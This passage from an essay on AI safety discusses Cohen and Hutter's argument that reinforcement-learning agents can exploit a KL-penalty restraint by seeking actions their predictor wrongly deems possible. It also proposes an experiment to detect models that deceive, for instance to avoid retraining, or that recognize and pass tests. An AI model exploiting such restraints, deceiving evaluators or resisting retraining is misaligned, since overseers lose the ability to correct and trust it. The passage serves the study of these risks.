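Cohen and Hutter defend only systems that learn by imitation. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a serious extinction risk, because they are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. This matters for using a current chatbot as H', since companies usually train chatbots to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning.

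Developers try to control the second stage by penalizing the KL divergence between the new model and the original predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this isn't reliable. A predictor that is uncertain what a trusted person would do has to assign some probability to things the person would never do. The penalty for doing one of these things would be infinite if the predictor gave it zero probability. But if the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that always does it incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward will outweigh.

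So a predictor can be harmless when people draw answers from it but still be a poor restraint on an agent that searches for the predictor's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical alternative, the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which relies on an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In the example, if any plausible model of the person gives the action a probability of zero, the agent can't take it without asking.

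This favors using a model trained only to predict text. But such a model may imitate people less well, since the large tuned models that Hu and colleagues tested predicted human answers better overall than the untuned ones. A builder may therefore have to choose between a model that the safety argument applies to and one that predicts people better.

Neither result shows whether prediction alone produces hidden goals. To test this, researchers could make three versions of H' from one base model. The first would only predict text, the second would also learn from H's transcripts, and the third would be trained further with reinforcement learning. H and all three versions would answer the same questions, including some where answering differently from H would benefit the model, for example by sparing it from retraining. Accidental errors should be no more common on those questions than on similar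 ones where the model has nothing to gain. If only the third version differed from H more often when it had something to gain, that would be good evidence for Cohen and Hutter's distinction. Researchers would have to repeat the test as models improve, because a weak model may be unable to deceive anyone.

A subagent that recognized the test could still pass it, so the researchers would also have to look inside the network. They could check whether planning machinery that doesn't help with prediction fades as training on human data continues, as it should if Cohen and Hutter's argument about the rock is right.

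It would also help to know how a model comes to plan. One participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky's argument observed that existing language models mostly plan by imitating people who plan, and that it was much easier to get them to plan by asking for this imitation than by having them predict a person's behavior when the prediction required solving a hard problem. If stronger models plan more readily when making such predictions, they may be planning in order to imitate, and it will be harder to argue that their plans are only copies of human ones.
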